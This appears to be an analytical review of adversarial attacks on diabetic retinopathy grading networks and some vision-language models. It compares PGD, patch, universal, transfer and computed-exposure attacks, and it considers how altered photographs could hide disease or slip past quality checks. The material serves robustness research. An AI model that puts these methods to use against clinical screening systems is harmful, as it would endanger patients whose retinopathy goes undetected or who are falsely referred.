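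| Photographs | Accuracy | AUC | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 91.0% | 0.910 | 90.4% |
| PGD, white-box | 0.00% | 0.000 | 100.0% |
| PGD, transferred | 0.01% | 0.002 | 90.9% |
| Patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0.000 | 99.2% |
| Patch, transferred | 3.9% | 0.000 | 97.5% |
| Ordinary patch (control) | 78.5% | 0.828 | 80.8% |

With about 10,600 test photographs, an accuracy of 0.01% means a single correct answer. The network was at least as confident in its wrong answers as it had been on clean photographs, so a clinic could not use low confidence as a warning. The control, an ordinary patch of the same size, lowered accuracy by only 12.5 percentage points, so the adversarial patches did not work simply by covering lesions.

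Finlayson and colleagues suggest that someone could attach a patch to the camera lens instead of altering the image files. Their experiment does not test this, because they added the patches digitally. A physical patch would also have to work through the camera's optics and under its lighting.

To reduce accuracy to 0%, an attacker must know the right answer for every eye and make the network give the wrong one. An attacker who wanted only to hide disease would leave photographs of healthy eyes unchanged. About four-fifths of the EyePACS photographs are below grade 2, so the network's accuracy would still be around 80%, although its sensitivity would be zero.

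A year later, Ma and colleagues repeated the white-box test with a range of limits. They used the same photographs, the same kind of network and images 224 pixels wide. At a limit of 1/255, FGSM reduced accuracy from 91.03% to 1.15%, and PGD reduced it to 0%. Carlini and Wagner's attack, which widens the gap between the highest wrong score and the correct one, reduced it to 0.04%. The three stronger attacks (PGD, a close variant of PGD, and Carlini and Wagner's) mostly succeeded even at limits below 1/255.

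These smallest perturbations are harder to use outside a laboratory. An ordinary image file stores brightness in whole steps, so a change of less than half a step disappears when software saves the picture. Such an attack works only for someone who can alter the pixel values after the grading software has opened the file.

### Are retinal photographs easier to attack than everyday ones?

Ma and colleagues concluded that less noise is needed to fool networks that grade retinal photographs than networks that classify everyday photographs, and that the same is true for chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions. For everyday photographs, they cite earlier work in which attacks on ImageNet networks often needed noise above 8/255. But those attacks were targeted, so they had to produce one chosen label out of 1,000, while an attack on a referral decision only has to flip a yes-or-no answer.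 The comparison therefore probably exaggerates the difference.

Their results on chest X-rays give a fairer idea of how the number of possible answers affects accuracy under attack. At a limit of 0.3/255, FGSM reduced accuracy to 16.3% with two possible diagnoses, 10.1% with three and 3.0% with four. Some of this difference is not due to the attack, since accuracy on clean X-rays was 94.0% with two diagnoses and 84.3% with four. An attack may likewise cause errors more easily in a network that returns five grades than in one that only decides on referral, although many of those errors may be of a single grade.

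Ma and colleagues offer two explanations for the vulnerability of medical networks. First, they suggest that fine biological texture makes a network sensitive to areas that have no bearing on the diagnosis, which gives an attacker more pixels to exploit. They drew saliency maps, which show how strongly the loss responds to each part of an image, and found that the sensitive area was much larger on some medical images than on everyday ones. Their evidence is a few example images, and they accept that everyday photographs can be just as textured.

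Ma and colleagues put more weight on the second explanation, that the networks are too large for the task. In the middle layers of ResNet-50, medical images produced simpler patterns than everyday photographs did. The researchers inferred that grading needs a much smaller network, and that the surplus capacity makes the loss rise steeply around each retinal photograph. When they plotted the loss while moving away from an image in two directions, up to 8/255 in each, it rose far more sharply around the medical images than around the everyday ones.

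That plot is weak evidence about the cause of the vulnerability. An attack works if a small perturbation can greatly increase the loss, so saying that the loss is steep almost restates that the network is vulnerable. A proper test would train networks of several sizes on the same photographs and attack them all with the same limit on perturbation size, but Ma and colleagues used only ResNet-50.

The faintness of early retinopathy may also contribute, because a network must respond strongly to small changes to detect a microaneurysm. However, this does not explain why PGD at 1/255 was almost as successful on skin photographs, where accuracy fell to 0.43%.

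Bortsova and colleagues object to the claim on different grounds. When they attacked through a surrogate model, which they consider more realistic, the noise became visible before it reached its full effect. Visibility also varied by image type. With the noise limited to 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1 (about two and a half brightness steps), it was already visible on chest X-rays but almost imperceptible on fundus photographs. The first authors judged this by eye from a sample of images compared side by side, and they recommend a blinded study with medical experts to settle the question.

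### One faint pattern for every photograph

PGD needs a new calculation for each photograph. A universal perturbation is a single faint pattern δ that changes the answer on most photographs:

h(x + δ) ≠ h(x) for most x, with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

To find such a pattern, the software works through a collection of photographs. Whenever the current pattern doesn't change a photograph's grade, the software adds the smallest extra change that does, then trims the pattern back to the limit. It repeats this pass until the pattern changes a chosen share of the grades. Applying the pattern then takes one addition per pixel value, which software between the camera and the network could do without any information about the patient.

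Mukherjee, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Adversarial Framework to Improve Adversarial Robustness for Diabetic Retinopathy Detection*, tested universal perturbations on the full five-step scale. They started seven networks from ImageNet weights, trained them on EyePACS and adapted the last layer to APTOS 2019, a public set of 3,662 graded photographs from Aravind Eye Hospital in India. For each network, they computed a perturbation that changed more than 90% of the grades on a subset of the photographs. They then applied all seven perturbations to every network. The table gives quadratic-weighted kappa, and the last column averages it over the perturbations computed for the other six networks.

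| Network | Clean | Its own pattern | Patterns from the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.86 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.85 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.83 | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| MobileNetV3 | 0.83 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| RegNet | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.85 | 0.44 | 0.12 |

On average, kappa fell from 0.83 to 0.28 when a network was attacked with the pattern made for it and to 0.34 with another network's, so the patterns worked almost as well on networks they weren't made for. Letting the seven networks vote helped somewhat, giving a kappa of 0.86 on clean photographs and between 0.48 and 0.73 under attack, depending on the pattern.

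ResNet-18 had a kappa of 0.44 even though its pattern changed more than 90% of the grades, possibly because many grades moved by only one step, which lowers kappa less than a larger move. The pattern may also have worked less well on photographs that the software did not use to compute it. Mukherjee and colleagues chose the strength of each pattern by the share of grades it changed, so these figures are not directly comparable with Ma and colleagues' results at 1/255.

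In the table, vulnerability did not rise consistently with network size, which gives little support to the idea that oversized networks are the problem. MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet-B0, among the smallest of the seven networks, did worst against their own patterns. EfficientNet-B4, a larger version of B0, kept a kappa of 0.41 against its own pattern but did worse than B0 against the other patterns. This is only a rough check, because a fair comparison would need patterns of equal strength.

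An attacker can compute a universal perturbation even without the network's weights or a surrogate. Koga and Takemoto (2021), in *Simple black-box universal adversarial attacks on medical image classification*, start with no perturbation. In each round, they add or subtract a random smooth wave pattern and keep the change if the network's total confidence in its original answers falls across a set of images. After up to 5,000 rounds, the resulting perturbation changed 40% to 90% of answers in most of their tests.

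Their results do not apply directly to fundus photographs. Their "referable diabetic retinopathy" task uses optical coherence tomography (OCT), which produces cross-sectional scans of the retina. The network sorts these scans into four classes, none of which is a retinopathy grade: normal, macular oedema, abnormal vessels beneath the retina, and drusen, which are deposits typical of macular degeneration. The same limitation applies to their group's previous study of universal perturbations, which used the same scans and networks.

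On the OCT scans, a pattern designed to make the network label scans "abnormal vessels" succeeded, while one designed to make it label them "normal" did no better than random noise. It would be useful to know whether fundus networks are also easier to push towards disease than away from it. The attack also needs the network's confidence scores and can take eight million queries (800 scans, 5,000 rounds and two trials per round). A clinic's product that returns only a decision to refer or not would not supply those scores.

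### Grading by lesions

All these networks map the whole photograph directly to an answer, but another design detects lesions first. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes IDx-DR, the first system that American regulators allowed to make a diagnosis without a doctor's interpretation. It has separate detectors for microaneurysms, haemorrhages and exudates, and a second program combines their outputs into a decision. Most of the detectors are convolutional networks, but the one for microaneurysms uses an older method based on a fixed bank of image features.

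Abràmoff and colleagues say that using several independent detectors makes the system more robust to small perturbations. This is plausible, because to hide disease in an eye with many lesions, an attacker would have to suppress different kinds of detections all over the retina by changing only the pixels around each lesion. But their trial of 900 patients measured accuracy on ordinary photographs, so it is not evidence about attacks.

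In *Susceptibility to misdiagnosis of adversarial images* (2018), Shah, Lynch and colleagues at the University of Iowa compared a lesion-based system with whole-image networks on adversarial examples and found the whole-image networks significantly more susceptible. According to Zbrzezny and Grzybowski, in *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), accuracy fell by 45% for the whole-image network and 0.6% for the lesion-based system.

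That difference is large, but the test favoured the lesion-based system. Shah and colleagues computed the perturbations on a separate whole-image network with a repeated version of FGSM and then transferred them. A lesion-based system has much less in common with that network than a whole-image system does, so it might have resisted the transferred perturbations even if a direct attack would succeed. Most of its detectors are probably vulnerable to a direct attack, because they are convolutional networks and an attacker with the weights can calculate their gradients.

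Shah and colleagues also started only from photographs with referable disease, so they tested whether an attack could hide disease, but not whether it could cause a false alarm. Causing a false alarm may be easier, since the attacker could choose the most vulnerable detector and the most convenient part of the retina. Three of the nine authors worked for IDx, the company that makes IDx-DR. An independent white-box test that tried both to hide disease and to cause false alarms in a lesion-based system would be far more informative.

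### What does an attacker need to know?

Most people who might want to alter a grade do not have the weights of a commercial product, so transfer attacks matter more in practice than white-box attacks. In Finlayson and colleagues' transfer test, the surrogate had the same design, ImageNet pretraining and training photographs as the target. Bortsova and colleagues removed these advantages one at a time.

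They trained two network designs, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121, to detect referable retinopathy in EyePACS photographs 512 pixels wide. Their attacker could alter the photograph but could not submit trial photographs to the target network. They divided the patients in the training data into two groups, with about 39,000 photographs in each, and kept another 10,644 photographs for testing. The noise limit was 0.02, which is barely visible, and each result below is an average over FGSM and PGD attacks.

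With both networks trained on the same half of the data, the main factor was whether they had started from ImageNet weights or from random ones:

| Target (AUC on clean photographs) | Surrogate | AUC under attack, same design | AUC under attack, different design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained (0.94) | Pretrained | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Pretrained (0.94) | Random start | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Random start (0.86) | Random start | 0.44 | 0.55 |
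| Random start (0.86) | Pretrained | 0.63 | 0.71 |

An AUC of 0.00 means that every diseased eye scored below every healthy one. An attacker who guessed the wrong design for the target network still reduced the AUC to 0.24 when both the attacker's network and the target had ImageNet pretraining. The attack had relatively little effect when only the target had this pretraining.

Two pretrained networks of the same design start from identical weights, which could explain why they share weaknesses. But pretraining also improved transfer between Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121, whose designs differ and so cannot start from identical weights. Bortsova and colleagues therefore think pretrained networks also keep some of the same features from ImageNet, and that this brings their decision boundaries closer together. A perturbation that moves a photograph across one network's boundary is then likely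 to move it across the other's. This may also be why Mukherjee and colleagues' patterns transferred so well, since all seven of their networks had the same pretraining and used the same photographs.

Attacks transferred less well when the surrogate and target networks had trained on different photographs. For randomly initialized networks of the same design, the target's AUC under attack was 0.44 when both had trained on the same photographs, 0.56 when the surrogate had trained on the other half of the data, and 0.75 when it had trained on only half of that half. When the designs differed, the corresponding AUCs were 0.55, 0.66 and 0.80. In the last case, the attack lowered the target's AUC by only 0.06.

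These networks had no ImageNet pretraining, which most developers use, so the results don't show that a company with private photographs is fairly safe. In another experiment, Bortsova and colleagues trained the target on only 3,906 photographs and the surrogate on about 39,000 different ones. With a random start, the attack had almost no effect, but the target was already poor, with an AUC of 0.61. When both networks were pretrained, the target's AUC fell from 0.88 on clean photographs to 0.13 under attack from a surrogate of the same design, or 0.45 from one of the other design.

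Private data alone therefore gives a pretrained network little protection. The result may still overstate the danger to a commercial product, because both sets of photographs came from EyePACS. A company's collection could differ in its cameras, patients and graders, and each difference might weaken transfer further. Avoiding pretraining would also help, but in Bortsova and colleagues' experiments it lowered the clean AUC from 0.94 to 0.86 with the larger training set and from 0.88 to 0.61 with the smaller one.

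Which attack works better also depends on the attacker's access to the target model. PGD was stronger than FGSM in Ma and colleagues' white-box test. In Bortsova and colleagues' transfer test with a random start, FGSM lowered the AUC to 0.44 and PGD only to 0.56. PGD probably fits its perturbation more closely to details of the surrogate that the target does not share. It also changes some pixels by less than the limit, while FGSM changes nearly all of them by the full amount.

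Finally, the attacker needs to know how the software prepares a photograph. Bortsova and colleagues assume that the altered image goes directly into the network, but a real system first crops and shrinks it. When a screening photograph is shrunk to 224 pixels across, about 80 original pixels are combined into each new one. An attacker who knows exactly which pixels are combined can change all 80 by the same amount, so the perturbation survives intact. If the attacker's guess is slightly off, each new pixel mixes in changes intended for its neighbours, and some of the changes cancel out.

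### Foundation models and systems that write reports

Many newer systems adapt a large pretrained network, called a foundation model. Researchers can download the weights of one such model, RETFound. Li and colleagues lowered RETFound's accuracy by altering the background of photographs, but they did not calculate which changes would cause errors.

*Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (2025) describes a single, almost invisible noise pattern that worsens the performance of foundation models for pathology, the study of tissue under the microscope. The researchers computed the pattern using one model, UNI2-h, but it also worsened the performance of six others whose weights and gradients they did not use. A similar attack could work on networks that grade fundus photographs, but the size of the effect may differ because tissue slides look very different.

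Vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and reply in words, are also open to transferred attacks. In *When Background Matters*, Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026) left the diagnostically important part of each image untouched and perturbed up to ten patches of background. They computed the perturbation on four versions of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with descriptions, and designed it to draw the target model's attention towards the background. They used a language model to score, from 0 to 1, how far each reply had changed to a wrong but believable diagnosis.

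With the noise limited to 4/255, the score was 0.43 for Qwen2.5-VL, an open model, and 0.33 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At 16/255, the scores were 0.74 and 0.48. These limits are much larger than the one or two brightness steps that defeat a grading network in a white-box attack, but this attacker had no access to the target. The 1,000 test images were X-rays, CT and MRI scans, mammograms, ultrasound images and pictures of skin.

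This attack would be harder to set up on a fundus photograph, because haemorrhages and exudates can appear almost anywhere on the retina. Only the black border around the retina is certain to contain no disease, and the grading software crops out most of it.

Bortsova and colleagues' finding about shared pretraining is the closest guide for a grader built on RETFound. An attacker can download the same weights as the developer, adapt them to EyePACS and use the result as a surrogate for the grader. Repeating the study's experiment with RETFound weights instead of ImageNet weights would show how much this helps the attacker.

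## Can a change of exposure be computed to produce a wrong grade?

An attacker who adds noise has to keep it to a few brightness steps, because coloured grain looks wrong in a retinal photograph. But clinic staff expect some photographs to be too bright, too dark or shaded on one side, so an attacker can make much larger changes without raising suspicion if they look like bad lighting.

Cheng and colleagues, who described exposure faults as a multiplication of the photograph by a map, also developed ways to compute an exposure that causes a wrong grade. When they had access to a network's weights, their two main methods produced a wrong grade on 98% to 100% of photographs. The method with the more natural-looking results had little success on other networks, and the one that worked well on them left photographs visibly overexposed. These results come from the 2020 version of the study. The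 2024 journal version, *Adversarial Exposure Attack on Diabetic Retinopathy Imagery Grading*, uses the same three network designs and reports high image quality and successful transfer to other networks.

### A separate brightness factor for every pixel

The simplest exposure attack adjusts the exposure map E in the way that PGD adjusts pixel values. The attacker looks for

the E that maximises J(φ(X ⊙ E), y), with ‖E − 1‖ₚ < ε

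Here X is the photograph, φ the network, y the correct grade and J the loss. The condition on the right keeps the map close to 1.

Multiplying each pixel by its own factor is very nearly a noise attack. The gradient for a factor equals the pixel's gradient times the pixel's value, so the two gradients have the same sign. The attack therefore pushes each pixel in the same direction as FGSM would, but it changes bright pixels more than dark ones and leaves black pixels unchanged. For example, a factor of 1.05 adds six brightness steps to a pixel at 120 and half a step to a pixel at 10.

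The formula does not require neighbouring pixels to have similar factors. Two adjacent pixels with a value of 120 can get factors of 1.05 and 0.95 and end up at 126 and 114. The result is grain, which no lamp produces, and Cheng and colleagues rejected the method mainly for that reason. They also argued that such maps would seldom transfer to other networks, although their own results suggested otherwise.

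Speckle noise, like a change of exposure, multiplies pixel values. *Adversarial Attack and Defence through Adversarial Training and Feature Fusion* (2021) used it to attack networks that recognise retinopathy in fundus photographs. Zbrzezny and Grzybowski object that a person can spot the altered photographs at first glance.

### Blending brighter and darker copies

To avoid grain, Cheng and colleagues borrowed a technique from photography. A photographer who is unsure of the light takes the same picture at several exposures, and software can then blend the best parts of each. Their bracketed exposure fusion (BEF) makes the copies by arithmetic from a single photograph:

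Xᵢ = X · 2^eᵢ, with each eᵢ between −λ and λ

An eᵢ of 1 doubles the brightness, and −1 halves it. The software then blends the copies with weights that add up to 1 at each place, and the attacker tunes these weights.

Take a pixel with a value of 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and three copies with exponents of −1, 0 and 1. The pixel has the values 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 in the three copies. Equal weights give

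(0.2 + 0.4 + 0.8) / 3 = 0.467

and weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 give

0.1 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.66

The second set of weights brightens the pixel by a factor of 1.65. If no weight is negative, the result stays between 0.2 and 0.8.

Blending each pixel separately would still produce grain, because it is equivalent to using a free exposure map with factors limited to a fixed range. BEF therefore blends the copies inside a Laplacian pyramid, which separates a picture into fine detail, coarser detail and overall brightness. To build one, software blurs the photograph and shrinks it to half its width. It then enlarges the small version and subtracts it from the original, which leaves the fine detail lost in shrinking. The software repeats these steps on the small version as often as required. The pyramid consists of all the sets of differences and the last, smallest picture, and adding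 them together restores the original.

A row of four pixels can show the arithmetic, with averages of neighbouring pairs in place of a proper blur. The pixel values are 120, 120, 80 and 120, where the 80 is a microaneurysm. The pairs average 120 and 100, and the average of those two is 110.

| Level | Content | Original | Factor chosen by the attacker | After the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fine differences | 0, 0, −20, +20 | 0.5 | 0, 0, −10, +10 |
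| 2 | Coarser differences | +10, −10 | 1 | +10, −10 |
| 3 | Overall brightness | 110 | 1.1 | 121 |

BEF has separate weights for each level of the pyramid. Brightening a photograph multiplies every number in its pyramid by the same factor, so blending the copies has the same effect as multiplying each number in the original pyramid by a factor that the attacker controls. With the factors in the table, the row becomes 131, 131, 101 and 121. The row is brighter on average, and the dot is 20 to 30 steps darker than the pixels around it instead of 40.

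This structure explains why BEF produces so little grain. A factor at the third level changes a whole block of pixels together. A factor at the first level can act on a single pixel, but in a plain area of retina the fine differences are close to zero and stay close to zero when multiplied. The attack can therefore strengthen or weaken detail already in the photograph but can hardly add any where there is none.

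BEF's changes still don't quite match what a camera would produce. A badly aimed lamp multiplies the detail and the overall brightness at one place by about the same factor, but BEF can brighten an area while fading its detail, which looks more like haze than a lighting fault.

The software finds the weights by starting from the unaltered blend and adjusting them in gradient steps of size α for a set number of rounds, as PGD adjusts pixel values. The range of the copies, the step size and the number of rounds determine how far the photograph can change, because BEF has no perturbation limit on pixel values.

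### Mixing in the neighbouring pixels

Cheng and colleagues found that BEF's perturbations rarely worked on a second network, and they suspected that one weight per copy was too few to represent complicated patterns. Their convolutional version (CBEF) replaces each weight with a small grid of weights, normally 3 by 3, so a pixel's new value depends on that pixel and its eight neighbours in every copy. With three copies, each position has 27 weights instead of three, and they still add up to 1. Unlike an ordinary convolutional layer, CBEF uses a different grid at each position.

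The grids allow the attacker to blur, sharpen or slightly shift detail as well as brighten it. For example, a grid with equal weights replaces a pixel with the average of the nine. An isolated dot at 80 in surroundings at 120 becomes

(80 + 8 × 120) / 9 ≈ 116

so the difference falls from 40 steps to four. No change of lighting does this, so calling CBEF an exposure attack is only partly accurate.

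An altered photograph counts as an adversarial example only if it still shows the same disease as the original. If the attack has blurred away the only microaneurysm, or overexposed the exudates until they disappear, a careful human grader might give the photograph the same wrong grade as the network. That error would still be harmful in a clinic, but it would not show a weakness specific to the network.

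The concern that fading a photograph hides lesions applies only when the network misses disease. Cheng and colleagues show a healthy eye that a ResNet50 graded correctly before the attack and as moderate retinopathy afterwards. Fading cannot explain that error, because the eye had no lesions to hide. The false grade is high enough to trigger a referral.

### The test on three grading networks

Cheng and colleagues used EyePACS photographs covering all five grades. They attacked a ResNet50, a MobileNet and an EfficientNet, each pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on EyePACS.

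Six attacks that add noise served as a comparison. FGSM takes a single step. IFGSM takes repeated smaller steps, much as PGD does, and MIFGSM also carries over part of the direction from earlier rounds so that the direction reverses less easily. The other three are "translation-invariant" versions of these, which smooth the gradient so that the perturbation depends less on each pixel's exact position. The noise could change a pixel by up to 32 brightness levels out of 255. The exposure attacks used a step size α of 0.01.

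In white-box attacks, where the perturbation is tested on the network used to compute it, BEF succeeded on 98.6% of photographs for ResNet50, 99.7% for MobileNet and 98.1% for EfficientNet. CBEF succeeded on 99.6%, 100% and 99.6%, respectively. The four repeated noise attacks all reached 100%, so the exposure methods do not improve the success rate, but they may have an advantage in how the photograph looks.

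FGSM did surprisingly badly, at 10.7% to 13.9%, given that Ma and colleagues had used it to defeat a referral network with a limit of one brightness step. A jump of 32 steps is probably far too large for the gradient to be a useful guide, and a smaller limit might have worked much better.

The success rate also counts every wrong grade equally, whether an eye is moved from grade 3 to 4 or from 4 to 0. The first patient would still be referred, but the second would be sent home with proliferative disease. The study does not break the errors down by grade, but the proportion of each grade in EyePACS allows a rough estimate. If 73.5% of the test photographs were grade 0, as in the training set, at least 72.1 percentage points of BEF's 98.6% success rate on ResNet50 came from healthy eyes, so about three-quarters of its successes were false alarms.

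An attack with a low success rate may also be dangerous. With the same mix of grades, a perturbation that made the network return grade 0 for every photograph would hide all the disease but have a success rate of only 26.5%.

### How well the attacks transfer

Cheng and colleagues tested transfer by computing perturbations on each of the three networks and trying them on the other two. For each pair of networks, the table compares their methods with the best of the six noise attacks.

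| Computed on | Tried on | BEF | CBEF | Best noise attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | MobileNet | 9.5% | 84.6% | 62.9% |
| ResNet50 | EfficientNet | 10.9% | 81.8% | 20.9% |
| MobileNet | ResNet50 | 7.8% | 37.0% | 47.4% |
| MobileNet | EfficientNet | 8.1% | 82.9% | 21.6% |
| EfficientNet | ResNet50 | 9.1% | 24.9% | 54.7% |
| EfficientNet | MobileNet | 8.7% | 47.1% | 32.2% |

BEF may not have transferred at all. When the target was ResNet50, FGSM succeeded on 7.7% and 7.5% of photographs, its translation-invariant version on 7.7% and 7.4%, and a five-level version of BEF on 7.7% both times. Attacks this different should not have such similar success rates unless something else is causing the errors. The same photographs may lie so near the boundary between two grades that almost any change to them changes their grade, or the network may have been wrong about them from the start. The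 network's accuracy on clean photographs, which the study does not report, would help to settle this, as would a control like the shuffled noise that Bortsova and colleagues used.

CBEF transferred between networks, but very unevenly. Perturbations computed on ResNet50 worked on both other networks, and those computed on MobileNet worked on EfficientNet, each time on more than 80% of photographs. In the opposite directions, they worked on between 24.9% and 47.1%. The reason may be that ResNet50 tolerates overexposure best and EfficientNet worst, so an overexposure severe enough to change ResNet50's grades would also change the others'. This could be tested by gradually brightening clean photographs and recording when each network's grades begin to change. However, the software runs for a set number of rounds and does not run longer on a network that is harder to fool, which is a reason to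 doubt this explanation.

The pattern also doesn't match what similarity of design would suggest. EfficientNet uses a type of building block from the MobileNet family, yet perturbations computed on EfficientNet worked against MobileNet on fewer than half the photographs.

When ResNet50 was the target, ordinary IFGSM noise beat CBEF both times. The noise attacks may also have been weaker than they could have been. Bortsova and colleagues had used much fainter noise, computed on a surrogate of a different design, to reduce a pretrained network's AUC to 0.24. By contrast, IFGSM noise of up to 32 steps, computed on ResNet50, caused errors on only 14.3% of photographs in MobileNet and 15.2% in EfficientNet. An AUC for referral and a success rate over five grades are not directly comparable, but the difference is large enough to suggest that CBEF's lead is partly due to weak noise attacks.

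All three networks also shared the same pretraining and training photographs, which helps an attack transfer between them. CBEF would probably do worse against a commercial product trained on private photographs, though nobody has measured how much worse.

A smooth perturbation might still have a practical advantage over noise. In *ALA*, Sun, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2022) developed an attack that alters the lightness of everyday photographs. They point out that noise perturbations vary rapidly from pixel to pixel, and say that this usually makes them transfer poorly and lets denoising software remove them. A change that covers a block of pixels should survive denoising. It should also survive when grading software shrinks the photograph, even if the attacker slightly misjudges which pixels the software combines. However, smoothness alone did not make BEF transfer.

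### Pyramid depth and grid size

Cheng and colleagues varied the number of pyramid levels and the grid size. The table gives the lowest of the three white-box success rates and the average over the six transfer tests. A single level means no pyramid, and a 1-by-1 grid is BEF.

| Levels | Grid | Lowest white-box success | Average transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × 1 | 100% | 58% |
| 1 | 3 × 3 | 100% | 43% |
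| 1 | 5 × 5 | 100% | 44% |
| 3 | 1 × 1 | 98.1% | 9% |
| 3 | 3 × 3 | 99.6% | 60% |
| 3 | 5 × 5 | 94.9% | 35% |
| 5 | 1 × 1 | 84.2% | 8% |
| 5 | 3 × 3 | 88.9% | 39% |

The most surprising result is in the first row, where the attack uses one level and one weight per copy. It then blends each pixel separately and is almost the same as the free exposure map. It transferred on 58% of photographs on average, nearly as often as the standard CBEF (three levels, 3 by 3), and did better than CBEF on three of the six pairs. Perturbations computed from EfficientNet transferred worst with CBEF, but with this setting they succeeded on 64% of photographs against ResNet50 and 80.9% against MobileNet.

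So the claim that a free map can hardly transfer looks wrong. The convincing objection to a free map is its grain. Adding the pyramid removed most of the grain but also most of the transfer. The 3 by 3 grids restored the transfer but heavily overexposed the images.

It's also unclear how much of the 60% is due to a lucky choice of settings. Every neighbouring combination did much worse, at 35% to 43% with grids larger than one pixel, and it isn't obvious why three levels and a 3 by 3 grid work so well together. An attacker without access to the target could not try every combination to find the best one, which also differed between targets. From EfficientNet to ResNet50, CBEF succeeded on 24.9% of photographs with three levels and 50.3% with five.

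Deeper pyramids also weakened the white-box attack, most of all on EfficientNet, where BEF fell from 100% with one level to 84.2% with five. A drop is expected because deeper pyramids give up control over single pixels, but 84.2% is still very high for an attack that mostly makes smooth changes.

### Do the altered photographs look natural?

Cheng and colleagues judged appearance with two automatic measures, SSIM and BRISQUE. SSIM (structural similarity) compares the altered photograph with the original in small windows. If μₓ and μᵧ are the average brightness of a window in the two versions, σₓ and σᵧ the standard deviations and σₓᵧ the covariance, then

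SSIM = [(2μₓμᵧ + c₁)(2σₓᵧ + c₂)] / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂)]

The small constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by numbers near zero. The software averages the result over all windows, and a score of 1 means the two photographs are identical.

A simple case gives a feel for the scale. If every pixel becomes brighter by a factor k and nothing clips, the formula without its constants reduces to

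SSIM = [2k / (1 + k²)]²

| Brightness multiplied by | SSIM |
|---|---|
| 1.10 | 0.99 |
| 1.19 | 0.97 |
| 1.50 | 0.85 |
| 1.85 | 0.70 |

BEF's average SSIM never fell below 0.97 in the main comparison. Brightening the whole photograph by 19% gives about the same score. Individual photographs could score a little lower, and one printed example has an SSIM of 0.958. The highest SSIM among the noise attacks was 0.95.

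CBEF's best average was only about 0.7, and two of the printed examples scored 0.668 and 0.76. That is as much change as making the photograph 85% brighter. Brightening it evenly by that much would clip every value above 138 to 255, so many exudates would merge into the retina around them. CBEF does not brighten evenly, so the comparison is only a rough guide, but Cheng and colleagues confirm that it tends to fool the network by overexposing the photograph.

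The black area around the retina inflates these SSIM averages. In a square photograph that just fits the bright disc, black corners make up about 21% of the area. Multiplication leaves black pixels unchanged, so SSIM there is close to 1. An average of 0.70 over the whole square therefore corresponds to about 0.62 over the retina.

SSIM also needs the original photograph, which clinic staff never see if an attacker alters the file before it reaches them. They can only judge whether the picture they receive looks like a plausible photograph of an eye. BRISQUE (blind/referenceless image spatial quality evaluator) is closer to how they judge it because it scores a single image, and lower scores are better. BEF and CBEF both scored around 20, and all six noise attacks did worse. On one of the printed examples, BEF scored 12.9, CBEF 25.94 and the best noise attacks 37.39.

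These scores establish that the exposure attacks leave little grain. They say much less about exposure, because of how BRISQUE works. For each pixel, it subtracts the average brightness of the surrounding area and divides by the local standard deviation plus 1. It then compares the statistics of the results with those of photographs that people have rated for quality. Suppose a pixel at 100 lies in an area with an average of 120 and a standard deviation of 10. Its adjusted value is

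(100 − 120) / (10 + 1) = −1.82

Doubling the brightness of the whole area gives

(200 − 240) / (20 + 1) = −1.90

BRISQUE's first step therefore removes most of the effect of a smooth change in lighting. An overexposed photograph can score well if it is free of noise and not too much of it is clipped.

The standard version of BRISQUE also learned from people's ratings of everyday scenes that researchers had damaged by compression, blur and noise. A fundus photograph has a large area of pure black, few sharp edges and a narrow range of colours, so its statistics are unusual even when its quality is good. BRISQUE may still rank fundus photographs correctly by how noisy they are, but a score of 20 does not mean that an ophthalmologist would find the picture natural.

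No clinician rated the images. Cheng and colleagues recognise that doctors or camera operators would discard a badly altered photograph, but they rely on the two measures to infer what people would accept. A better test would be to mix altered photographs with unaltered ones of varying quality, and ask experienced graders which were good enough to grade and what grade they would give. Their grades would also show how often CBEF had hidden the disease from people as well as the network.

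### Would a quality gate reject them?

Cheng and colleagues did not put an image-quality check in front of their networks. BEF's changes are small enough that the altered images would probably pass one, since even the EyeQ label "Usable" allows slight faults and some uneven lighting.

A quality gate is much more likely to reject CBEF's photographs, although Sulman and colleagues' risk estimate failed on severe overexposure, which CBEF tends to produce. *НАДЕЖНЫЙ ИИ ДЛЯ СЕТЧАТКИ* ("Reliable AI for the Retina", 2025) tested a ResNet-50 for referable retinopathy on three public collections with six kinds of artificial damage. Its quality gate held back only 8% of the damaged photographs, but this still reduced missed disease from 135 to 107 cases per 10,000 screenings. Many of the damaged photographs it let through were presumably still gradable. The damage followed fixed recipes, whereas an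 attacker could choose an exposure that the gate accepts.

An attacker without the network's weights faces a trade-off. BEF's photographs would probably get past a gate but have little effect on an unfamiliar network, while CBEF's would be more effective but easier to notice. An attacker with the weights can use BEF.

### Computed exposures and real cameras

The study shows that three common network designs have a very high worst-case error under computed changes in brightness and contrast. It does not measure how often a real camera would cause such errors.

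The results on ordinary bad photographs suggest that such errors are far less common in practice. Fu and colleagues' ResNet-50 correctly graded 90.7% of the rejected EyeQ photographs, while BEF made a network of the same design misgrade 98.6% of photographs with changes that were slight as measured by SSIM. The 90.7% is probably too high because the human graders missed some disease, but that could hardly account for the whole difference.

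BEF can vary exposure in far more ways than a camera can. A photograph 224 pixels wide has about 66,000 positions in a three-level pyramid, and the attacker can choose a separate set of weights for each one. The software also uses the correct grade of each eye and computes a new exposure for every photograph. A faulty lamp puts roughly the same shading on every photograph, and a few numbers are enough to describe it. It would therefore be very hard to carry out this attack by tampering with the lamp instead of the image file, and harder still to reproduce CBEF's mixing of neighbouring pixels that way.

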